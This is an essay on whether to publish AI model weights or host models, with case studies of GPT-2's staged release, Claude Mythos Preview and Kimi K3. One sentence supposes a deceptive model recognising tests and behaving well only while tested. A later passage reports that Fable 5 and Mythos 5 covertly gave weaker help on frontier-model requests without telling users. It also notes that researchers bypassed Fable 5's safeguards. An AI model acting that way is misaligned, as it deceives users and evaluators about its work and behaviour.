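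Amodei instead wants governments to require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks, and would show whether open models are more dangerous, so no one would need to assume that they are. He concedes that the testing would have to be global to work, with even China's government taking part. He thinks it might do so, at least on biological weapons, because preventing them is in its interest too.

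A publisher of model weights can't correct what the testers missed, so it needs stronger evidence of safety than a provider that hosts its model. Even if both must test their models, the same result could justify hosting a model but not publishing its weights. The effect of a testing requirement would depend heavily on which models a regulator counted as "sufficiently capable" and which results it allowed to stop a release.

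### How the argument works

The reasoning that OpenAI, Shevlane and Amodei share has four steps:

1. When a developer releases a model, nobody knows all the harm it could do.
2. Some of the harm becomes visible only after people start using the model.
3. A provider that hosts the model can respond by restricting or withdrawing it.
4. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that response for good.

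Better testing would reduce the uncertainty but is unlikely to remove it. O'Brien, Ee and Williams point out in *Deployment Corrections* (2023) that testers cannot try every use, and that some failures arise only when a model interacts with other software or determined attackers. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Models can also become more capable after release, as people find better ways to prompt them or connect them to other tools. A developer could therefore publish weights that are harmless with current tools and be unable to withdraw them if better tools make them dangerous.

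Without switching a model off, a hosting provider can ban users, limit the number of requests, filter answers, remove features or forbid certain uses. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit on requests, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. The company then learns that somebody is using them to destabilise a small country's government, and it restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services. Real companies have also withdrawn whole models quickly. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days because its output included made-up information.

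OpenAI gave up these options when it published the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people download it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. O'Brien and colleagues note that data-centre owners could still shut down a large service built on such a model. That would help against a huge spam operation, but not against someone who needs a few answers about a virus and can run the model privately.

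The argument depends most on the claim that a provider can respond quickly and effectively enough. Automated systems can do damage faster than people can react. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. A provider can set automatic triggers for such cases, but triggers that are too sensitive will repeatedly cut off customers for no reason.

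Withdrawing a model may also not remove the capability from the world. A rival can train its own model on a hosted model's answers, a technique called distillation, and the provider cannot withdraw the rival's model. Shevlane suggested limiting how many questions each user could ask. Four years later, Amodei wrote that large-scale distillation could bring Chinese developers within a few months of the most advanced American models.

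How reliably the provider has to respond depends on how much harm the model could do. In the earlier worked example, a lab that hosted a model before publishing it had to catch a hidden danger about 65% of the time to do better than by publishing at once. If a dangerous model did ten times as much harm (−250 instead of −25), catching the danger about 8% of the time would be enough. But the lab would have to catch it about 70% of the time for hosting to be better than never releasing the model, if an unused model counts as 0. The power to withdraw is therefore a good reason to host the most dangerous models rather than publish them, though it does little to justify offering them to the public at all.

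The case is strongest for biology. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while defence would take years even in the best case. Withdrawing the model after an outbreak would be too late to stop that attack. Keeping control of the model would help if the provider noticed a suspicious user or blocked a dangerous method before anyone completed it.

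The case is more mixed for cyberattacks. Defenders can fix many software flaws in days or weeks, so a provider may need to restrict a model only temporarily. Defenders also want to use the model themselves. For ordinary writing or translation, the power to withdraw a model is worth little, and users give up a lot if they cannot run it themselves.

### The provider's interest in control

Hosting companies make money from the control they defend as a safety measure, and the first reason OpenAI listed for the GPT-3 API was revenue. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, worry that scrutiny of open models could lead to regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Stratechery sympathizes with people who regard Anthropic's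 warnings as marketing. Anthropic had called Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public, and two months later it released Fable, a version of Mythos with guardrails.

Nobody can recall published weights, and that is true even if the company pointing it out profits from the claim. The conflict of interest matters more when a lab judges a particular model too dangerous to publish, because outsiders may be unable to check that judgment. Amodei's proposal partly answers this concern, since the tests would apply to Anthropic's own models and he opposes a ban that would shield American companies from competition. But the argument from irreversibility implies that regulators should demand more evidence from publishers of weights than from hosting companies, and the hosting companies would still gain from that. Commercial interest does not fully predict a company's position. Google and OpenAI also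 depend on selling hosted models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observes, yet both signed the July 2026 industry letter in support of open weights and Anthropic did not.

Anthropic's defenders can also point to models it kept from paying customers. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company held Mythos back for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company had no plan to release an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos.

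On 30 November Amodei announced another delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) describes a delay in training. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, which makes the delay hard to treat as proof of sacrifice.

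Profit may be a bigger obstacle to withdrawing a model once it is on sale. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a company that withdraws a model may break its customers' products, face legal claims and lose business to less cautious rivals. Tay and Galactica were easy to withdraw partly because few people relied on them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI companies could share the losses through a mutual insurance pool, as shipowners do, so that a company could better afford to withdraw a model.

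### When companies or governments misuse the power

A provider can also use its control against its own customers. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes the models' testing and limits, Anthropic disclosed that the models would detect requests about developing frontier language models and give less effective help without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, the day after the launch, that AI researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible. Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought the company should have dropped that category of refusals. Public pressure worked quickly, but only because Anthropic had disclosed the policy. A researcher running an open model on their own machine would not have had to depend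 on that disclosure.

Governments can misuse the power to withdraw a model too. An order like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June works only because someone can switch the model off. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, argues that Anthropic made the same case as supporters of open weights when it objected to the order.

Shevlane accepts that structured access centralises power in developers' hands, but doubts that publishing weights would spread it evenly. Someone who downloads a model can use it as they like, but has no say over how others use it. People who already have power may also gain the most. For example, an employee can't ask to use an AI surveillance system on their boss, even if anyone can download one. Shevlane wants governments or independent bodies to set standards for who gets access to which capabilities. Those standards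 could restrain a company, but they offer little protection against a government that abuses its power.

Researchers need access that does not depend entirely on a company's goodwill. Shevlane proposes that they send the provider a tool for examining a model's inner workings, which the provider would run and return the results, or that vetted researchers get deeper access directly. Governments could require a minimum level of such access. Without a requirement, providers may admit very few people. OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its GPT-3 academic programme in 2020 and started with what it called "a very limited number". *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that such programmes could entrench existing inequalities between institutions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends letting credentialed researchers download some high-risk models. This would give them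 more freedom, but one leak would end the developer's power to withdraw the model.

Rules on withdrawal could limit both hasty shutdowns and reluctance to act. O'Brien and colleagues want companies to decide in advance what would trigger a restriction and who may order it. Contracts should permit withdrawal and require customers in critical fields to keep a fallback. When a company does restrict a model, it should contact safety-critical customers first, explain the problem and offer a replacement where it can. Outsiders could help review what went wrong, and in serious cases the model would stay offline until an independent review approved its return.

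A company could adopt most of these rules tomorrow, but they would not bind a government that ordered a shutdown.

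## The case for open release

Supporters of open release generally accept that nobody can recall published weights, but they favour publishing for three reasons. A release may add little to the danger from models that people can already download. Keeping weights private may also do lasting damage. And some users want a model that no company or government can take away.

### The July 2026 letter

Technology companies made the most prominent recent case for open release in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that 25 companies and organisations signed on 24 July. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, reported growing speculation at the time that the Trump administration would restrict open models, partly to counter the popularity of Chinese ones. The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft,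 Meta, IBM, Mistral, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI and Google signed within days. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an updated copy of the letter, lists more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

The signatories concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they still ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also want wider access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, and investment in shared datasets and testing tools. They ask policymakers to treat distillation as a normal technique and to deal with unlawful copying of closed models through narrower laws.

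Since the letter opposes a ban, companies such as OpenAI and Google could sign it without promising to publish anything.

Many signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Shepard (2026) points out that it could increase chip sales for firms like Nvidia. In *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, James (2026) found chipmakers, server vendors, cloud operators, security companies and venture funds among the first 25 signatories, but no company that sold access to a closed frontier model. But Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, observed that the three biggest absentees that day, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had the most to gain from a crackdown. A hosting company sells more subscriptions if other firms can't run their own models. Non-profits such as the Linux Foundation also signed, though they have less directly at stake.

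These interests are a good reason to check each side's claims about risk, which requires comparing what people can do with a new model to what they can already do without it.

### Releases that add little

The usual comparison is marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a procedure with six steps:

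1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six had left out steps needed to show that open models increased the danger. Those six might still have been right about the danger itself.

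The procedure does not always favour publication. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to software that finds security flaws automatically, they judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers had long had such tools, defenders could use the same models, and nobody had shown that criminals were successfully using open models for this purpose. But they judged it to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, and victims had already come forward.

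If a release adds almost nothing to what people can already do, it matters much less that nobody can undo it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, is an example. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below a frontier closed model from OpenAI on a test of practical biological know-how. But people could already download DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which performed about as well, so gpt-oss-120b added little. The best models on the test also came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of how human experts would score, so the existing risk may have been high.

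Whether releasing a model adds little risk depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently say which they use. With a post-AI baseline, each release raises the level of risk against which developers judge the next one.

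Suppose each new open model raises the yearly risk of some attack by 20% over the previous level. Every developer can truthfully report an increase of 20%. After ten releases, the risk is about 6.2 times its original level (1.2¹⁰), and nobody can withdraw any of the ten models. To prevent this, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls for companies or regulators to first set a stable limit on tolerable risk and then compare each increase with it.

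Several developers acting at once can cause a similar problem. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2%, or 96% if one developer stops. Each developer can therefore say that stopping alone would reduce the risk by only 3.2 percentage points, although the three together are responsible for all of it.

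A second risky model can also add more harm than it seems to. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider a company that weakens its safeguards because a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker ones. Misuse stays the same only if criminals know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold. Accidents, such as bad health advice, also become more common as more people use risky models.

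Defenders of a post-AI baseline reasonably reply that nobody can recall the earlier models, so a developer that refuses to publish another one does not remove the risk from those already released. To know what its own decision will change, the developer has to compare the outcome with the world as it is, with those models already available. A limit on total risk is more useful to a regulator, or to companies acting together, because they can influence the whole series of releases.

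Companies with hosted models reason in the same way. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, the safety policies of at least six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, referred to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. But unlike a publisher of weights, a company that hosts its model can restore the safeguards later.

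The baseline for judging an open-weight release should include only tools that can no longer be withdrawn. Publishing a capability that is available only through hosted models may add little to what people can do today, but it removes any chance of withdrawing that capability later. On the biology test, gpt-oss-120b added little even by this stricter standard, because DeepSeek and Moonshot had already published comparable models. The first open model to reach that level would not have met the standard so easily. Kapoor and colleagues rightly warn against assuming that hosted models are safe. A provider that would rarely notice misuse of its hosted model gives up less by publishing the weights.

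*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically measure models against existing tools. It proposes the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter ones for models well below it. This would save effort, but as closed models improve, a release that needed thorough checks last year might need only light ones this year, even if it is just as dangerous. The lighter checks would make sense only if society had become better at defending itself in the meantime.

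### What withholding costs

When developers keep their weights private, a few companies decide what everyone else may do with the models. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open weights let more people decide how a model should behave. They also warn that many products built on the same model may all fail in the same way. They compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, attacks on widely used processors that put a huge number of computers at risk at once.

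In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), AI policy writer Ben Brooks warns of "digital feudalism", in which small businesses and public agencies depend on AI that they can only rent from a few large firms. He objects that American companies in 2025 were publishing models behind the frontier and keeping their best ones private. OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before the more capable GPT-5, and Meta delayed its largest open model. Brooks counts over 38,000 published variants of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, which gives some idea of how much people modify open weights.

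When companies retire hosted models, scientists also lose the ability to repeat experiments on the same system. Kapoor and colleagues consider continued access to particular models essential for reproducible research. Safety filters can also limit research. One team needed a model without them to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech. Even with the weights, researchers who want to trace where a model's biases come from need its training data, which developers of open models often don't publish.

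Some of these losses are easier to reverse than others. A company that has kept a retired model's weights can restore access to the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Governments could therefore solve much of the problem by requiring companies to keep old versions available to researchers. Market power is harder to undo, because customers build their systems around a provider.

But open weights may do little to prevent concentration. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models would cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, while *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Publishing weights spares other companies that expense, but they still depend on a few chipmakers and on whoever can afford to train the next model. Brooks admits that only a few rich firms may be able to build frontier models, and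 that those firms may share them only for a time. The 2025 edition of the safety report described how open weights affect competition as a key gap in the evidence.

Developers who discount a release's risks because similar models are already available have to discount its benefits too. If gpt-oss-120b added little risk because people could already download models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, it may also have added little benefit, because researchers and businesses could already use those models. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to weigh a release's added benefits against its added risks, or to account for the downsides of not releasing.

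Supporters of open release can answer that a criminal may need only one capable model, while customers benefit from having several to choose from. This choice matters most to customers who cannot use Chinese models or do not want to depend on them. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, compares open models to Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet. He argues that if the United States restricts open weights, developers will build the next generation of software on foreign models.

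### Copies that nobody can switch off

For some users, permanence is a reason to want open weights. Brooks calls a hosting company's promises of privacy and continued access "parchment guarantees", because customers have to trust the company to keep them. People who have their own copy of the weights, and a computer that can run it, don't need such promises. The developer can't retire their copy, change it or take it away by going out of business. The Fable 5 suspension made this concern more concrete. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thought the suspension made it reasonable for the letter's signatories to worry about what the US government might do to open models.

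This benefit depends on the release being irreversible. If a developer could remotely disable every copy of a dangerous model, it could also disable a hospital's copy, and a government could order the developer to do so.

Having a copy gives users only partial protection. A government that can't delete the files can still order data centres to stop running the largest models and punish people for having copies. According to Brooks, members of Congress have repeatedly proposed laws that would make it a crime to upload, or even download, some open models. Copies also keep their flaws until their owners install a fix.

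Most users don't need the most capable model to protect themselves from a shutdown. A hospital that keeps an adequate open model in reserve can continue working, though perhaps less well, if its hosted service disappears. This is a strong reason to keep good open models available, but it is a reason to publish the most capable model only if people come to depend on that model for work that weaker ones can't do. Brooks worries that this will happen and wants open models at the frontier before it does. A developer could instead give selected hospitals the weights through a gated download, but that wouldn't help the hospitals it left out.

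A publisher also can't limit permanent copies to people who will use them well, so a criminal can keep the model as long as a hospital can.

### Whether openness helps defenders

The letter's signatories argue that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to find and repair weaknesses. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas many independent teams can examine an open model. The argument is particularly good for small organisations, which a company is unlikely to choose as partners for a defensive programme.

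However, when Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated flaw-finding to be low, they assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. They also assumed that better models would not drastically change the balance between attack and defence. If a developer openly releases the best model available, defenders lose their advantage in access because attackers get the model on the same day. The evidence is also from early 2024, long before Anthropic built Mythos 5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the balance between attack and defence as uncertain.

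The case for open release is stronger when defenders can repair the weakness that attackers exploit. A software company that uses an open model to find a flaw in its software can fix the flaw. Someone whose classmate uses an open image model to make fake sexual pictures of them has no comparable way to defend themselves with the model. Kapoor and colleagues think it is more practical in that case to stop people from distributing the pictures and the models made specially to produce them. Defences against biological attacks are also slow to develop.

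*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the wide spread of open models as inevitable and calls for greater resilience to their risks. This could mean screening synthetic DNA orders and stockpiling medicines to guard against biological threats, and keeping backups offline in case of cyberattacks. These measures would help against both open and closed models, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence of how well they work against harms from AI. A developer that relies on them to justify a release should check that they are in place and working.

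### How much evidence a restriction needs

Brooks would allow powerful open models by default. He would restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that could not be reduced by a measure with fewer drawbacks. Supporters of a restriction would have to provide evidence that met a minimum level of confidence, because he thinks speculative estimates are too weak a basis for limiting such a useful technology. He also points out that others besides developers can prevent harm. For example, banks can block payments, security companies can fix vulnerabilities, and suppliers can control the materials for dangerous weapons.

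In August 2025 Brooks thought the evidence did not meet his standard. He cited the 2025 safety report, which found that experts disagreed widely about the chance of losing control of AI and that AI's effect on the balance between attackers and defenders was unclear. He also wrote that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". For cyberattacks, that claim became much harder to defend once Anthropic had built models as good at exploiting vulnerabilities as Mythos 5.

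Irreversibility is a problem for Brooks's standard because the evidence he asks for may arrive only after release. Low confidence in a risk estimate can therefore be a reason to wait, if a few months of testing could improve the estimate.

If necessary, Brooks would require developers of frontier models to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute, and document their reasons for releasing. These steps would take time, but they would not keep open models permanently behind closed ones. The harder disagreement is over what to do when the evaluations are inconclusive. Brooks would let the developer publish, while someone who cares more about being able to withdraw a model would have the developer keep hosting it, without releasing the weights, until the evidence improved.

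## The case for release in stages

A developer with inconclusive evidence can release a model in stages instead of publishing it at once or keeping it private. It widens access in steps and can stop or change its plans between them. As in the earlier worked example, the delay is worthwhile only if the developer learns something from it.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Given an opening sentence, it could write several coherent paragraphs, although it sometimes repeated itself or described fires burning under water.

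OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, but released only a version less than a tenth of the size. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use them to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It knew that other groups could build a similar model, but hoped to keep their number small at first and give people time to discuss the consequences.

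In May it began calling this approach "staged release" and also began sharing the larger versions privately with research partners before publishing them.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version anyone could download | Versions that only partners had |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | None announced |
| May | 355 million | 774 million and 1.5 billion |
| August | 774 million | 1.5 billion |
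| 5 November | 1.5 billion | None |

The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) covered the final release the same day, 264 days after the announcement. In May, OpenAI had also published a large set of sample texts from all four model sizes, so outsiders could study the full model's writing without having the model.

Four institutions studied GPT-2 between release stages. Researchers at Cornell tested whether people believed its writing. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's output after fine-tuning.

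The Cornell team found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI said in August that such results made it more cautious. By November the team had tested three sizes of the model, and readers rated the credibility of the 355-million-parameter version 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to publish the full model.

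In that comparison, OpenAI measured the last step against its own previous one, the 774-million-parameter version it had published in August. The increase from the version it released in May was 0.84 points, compared with 0.19 from the August version. A developer can make every step look small by dividing a release into enough of them, and a rising baseline causes the same problem when several developers publish in turn.

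The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. But suppose one post in a hundred is machine-written and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. Among 10,000 posts, it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 that people wrote, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI thought a detector in real use would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

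The delay therefore replaced some guesses with measurements. It also influenced other developers for a while. Hugging Face decided not to publish the large version of its model, and the developers of Grover, a similar model, also staged their release.

OpenAI learned much less about actual misuse. In November it reported no strong evidence of misuse, but until then the public had only had the smaller versions, and OpenAI could not see what people did with them on their own computers. It looked for signs such as public discussion and shared code, so it could have missed someone planning a serious disinformation campaign who kept quiet or was waiting for a better model.

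It is also unclear what finding would have stopped the release. In August OpenAI said that a partner's results or malicious use of the 774-million version might change its plan, but it didn't say how bad they would have to be. Going ahead despite the Middlebury result may have been reasonable, since extremists could already fine-tune the August version. By November, though, the delay was helping the experiment more than public safety. Other groups had already published larger language models, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case.

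### What critics said about GPT-2

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that a group could train a copy of the model in a month with about $50,000 of rented computing power, or perhaps twice that after some trial and error. With its own hardware, a group could do it in ten months for about $20,000. The delay would therefore give the public at least a couple of months to prepare, which Howard welcomed. But a foreign government could easily pay $100,000 for a disinformation campaign, while many of the people who would have to resist it could not. Howard did not know whether OpenAI should publish.

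His estimate was fairly accurate. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One replicator, Vanya Cohen, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for identifying their own output.

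OpenAI's results partly support Cohen. Detectors worked better when researchers trained them on text from larger models. But OpenAI had published samples of that text, so researchers didn't need the weights to train detectors. They needed weights to study fine-tuned versions, which were harder to detect, and only the partners could do that with the full model.

Other reactions were mixed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release achieved little because the work was so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that AI research could not progress sustainably unless researchers considered how people might misuse their models. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had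 to create its own. This is a good reason to practice staged release on a fairly harmless model, as long as nobody treats this as evidence that staging would contain a dangerous one.

### How the meaning widened

With GPT-2, staged release meant publishing the weights of successively larger models. As leading companies stopped publishing their best weights, people began using the term for hosted models too. The term now covers almost any gradual widening of access. A company might start with a few trusted testers it can watch closely, or open a model to the public but hold back fine-tuning and the software that lets the model work on long tasks by itself.

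*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a model: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable weights, and fully open, where the training data and code are also public. The paper treats the choice between open and restricted use separately, because a developer can limit who uses a model at several of these levels.

Staged release is a way of moving between the other five levels, so it fits awkwardly as a level of its own. OpenAI first offered its image generator DALL·E 2 through a website and added an API seven months later. Stability AI hosted its image model Stable Diffusion in 2022 before the planned publication of the weights. These changes differ considerably in how much the developer can undo.

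| What widens | Example | What the developer can still take back |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the published model | GPT-2 | Nothing already published, though it can keep larger versions private |
| The group of people who may use a hosted model | Claude Mythos Preview | Future access for any of them |
| What users may do with a hosted model | Adding fine-tuning to an API | The new function |
| The form of access | Kimi K3, first hosted and then downloadable | Hosted access, but not the weights once they are out |

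*Beyond the Binary*, by the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes tiers of openness instead of a timetable. A risk assessment would determine how widely a developer could share a model, and the developer would publish the weights only with credible evidence that the risks could be effectively reduced. A model would stay at its current tier, possibly permanently, unless the evidence supported opening it further, whereas OpenAI expected to publish all of GPT-2 unless something went wrong.

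The proposal would also address an inconsistency between companies, since one can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. But someone must decide how much evidence is enough. If the standard is too vague, a developer can claim to have met it whenever it wants to publish, and if it is too strict, no capable model will qualify.

Many releases need no staging. If a model is only slightly more capable than those already available, a limited release will teach its developer little. The same is true if the developer's tests and monitoring are very good, because the developer will already have found most of what a limited release could reveal. Staging is most useful when a model is a large advance and the developer has reason to doubt its own tests.

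### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview was such an advance. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

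On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave access to the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use it for defensive work, such as looking for weaknesses in their own code and systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

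Anthropic did not plan to offer Mythos Preview to the public. It wanted to release models of similar ability eventually, after developing better safeguards and trying them on a less dangerous model. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, agreed with the restriction.

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the best account of how defenders used the time. In about six weeks, Anthropic and roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

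Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 projects:

- The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.
- People had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated.
- Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high or critical flaws.
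- Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530, or about 14%.

Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic expected many more repairs soon, because it normally gives maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw. It also thought it had missed some unannounced fixes. Still, the model could find flaws far faster than volunteers could repair them.

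The veteran security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objected that Anthropic had released too little detail for anyone to check its figures. On the first point, the UK's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. The second objection is harder to answer in full, because publishing details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. For some flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. The hash reveals nothing by itself, but once the details are public, anyone can use it to check that Anthropic had them earlier. An independent reviewer with confidential access could have checked the figures sooner.

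Anthropic widened access to its Mythos model on 2 June. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that about 200 organisations now had access and that the company would not name the new ones. These included suppliers to hospitals and power companies, makers of widely used code, and governments. Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners*, reported that Anthropic expected other providers to have similarly powerful models within six to 12 months.

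In its 22 May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of such a model. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with heavier safeguards, to everyone. Anthropic had made stronger safeguards the condition for a general release, but it had not named a test or score that outsiders could use to check whether it had met that condition. Amazon's researchers got around the safeguards within days of the release.

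Anthropic has continued to widen access for defenders. In August, its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reported that business customers of the company's code-scanning product could now have Mythos 5 check their software. In October, Anthropic opened a scheme with three levels of access, to which any security team could apply. The programme began with selected companies and became a more general system of tiers, while the weights stayed private throughout.

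### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI moved much faster with Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It announced the model and began hosting it on 16 July 2026, then published the weights eleven days later, on 27 July. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* contrasts this gap with GPT-2's 264 days, and with Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, whose developers published the weights the day they announced the models.

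Eleven days of public use can reveal some faults, and OpenAI needed two days to be sure that its GPT-4o update was sycophantic. But Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects usually takes several weeks, and sometimes months or years. If software maintainers take two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw, eleven days is also too short for most of them. If Moonshot had already decided to publish the weights regardless of what happened, the hosted period was part of a product launch and gave it no option to stop.

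Most people could not run Kimi K3 on 27 July, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between releasing a model and making it usable. It gives prices of about $25,000 and $32,000 for two leading Nvidia chips, so 64 would cost roughly $1.6 million to $2 million before servers and electricity.

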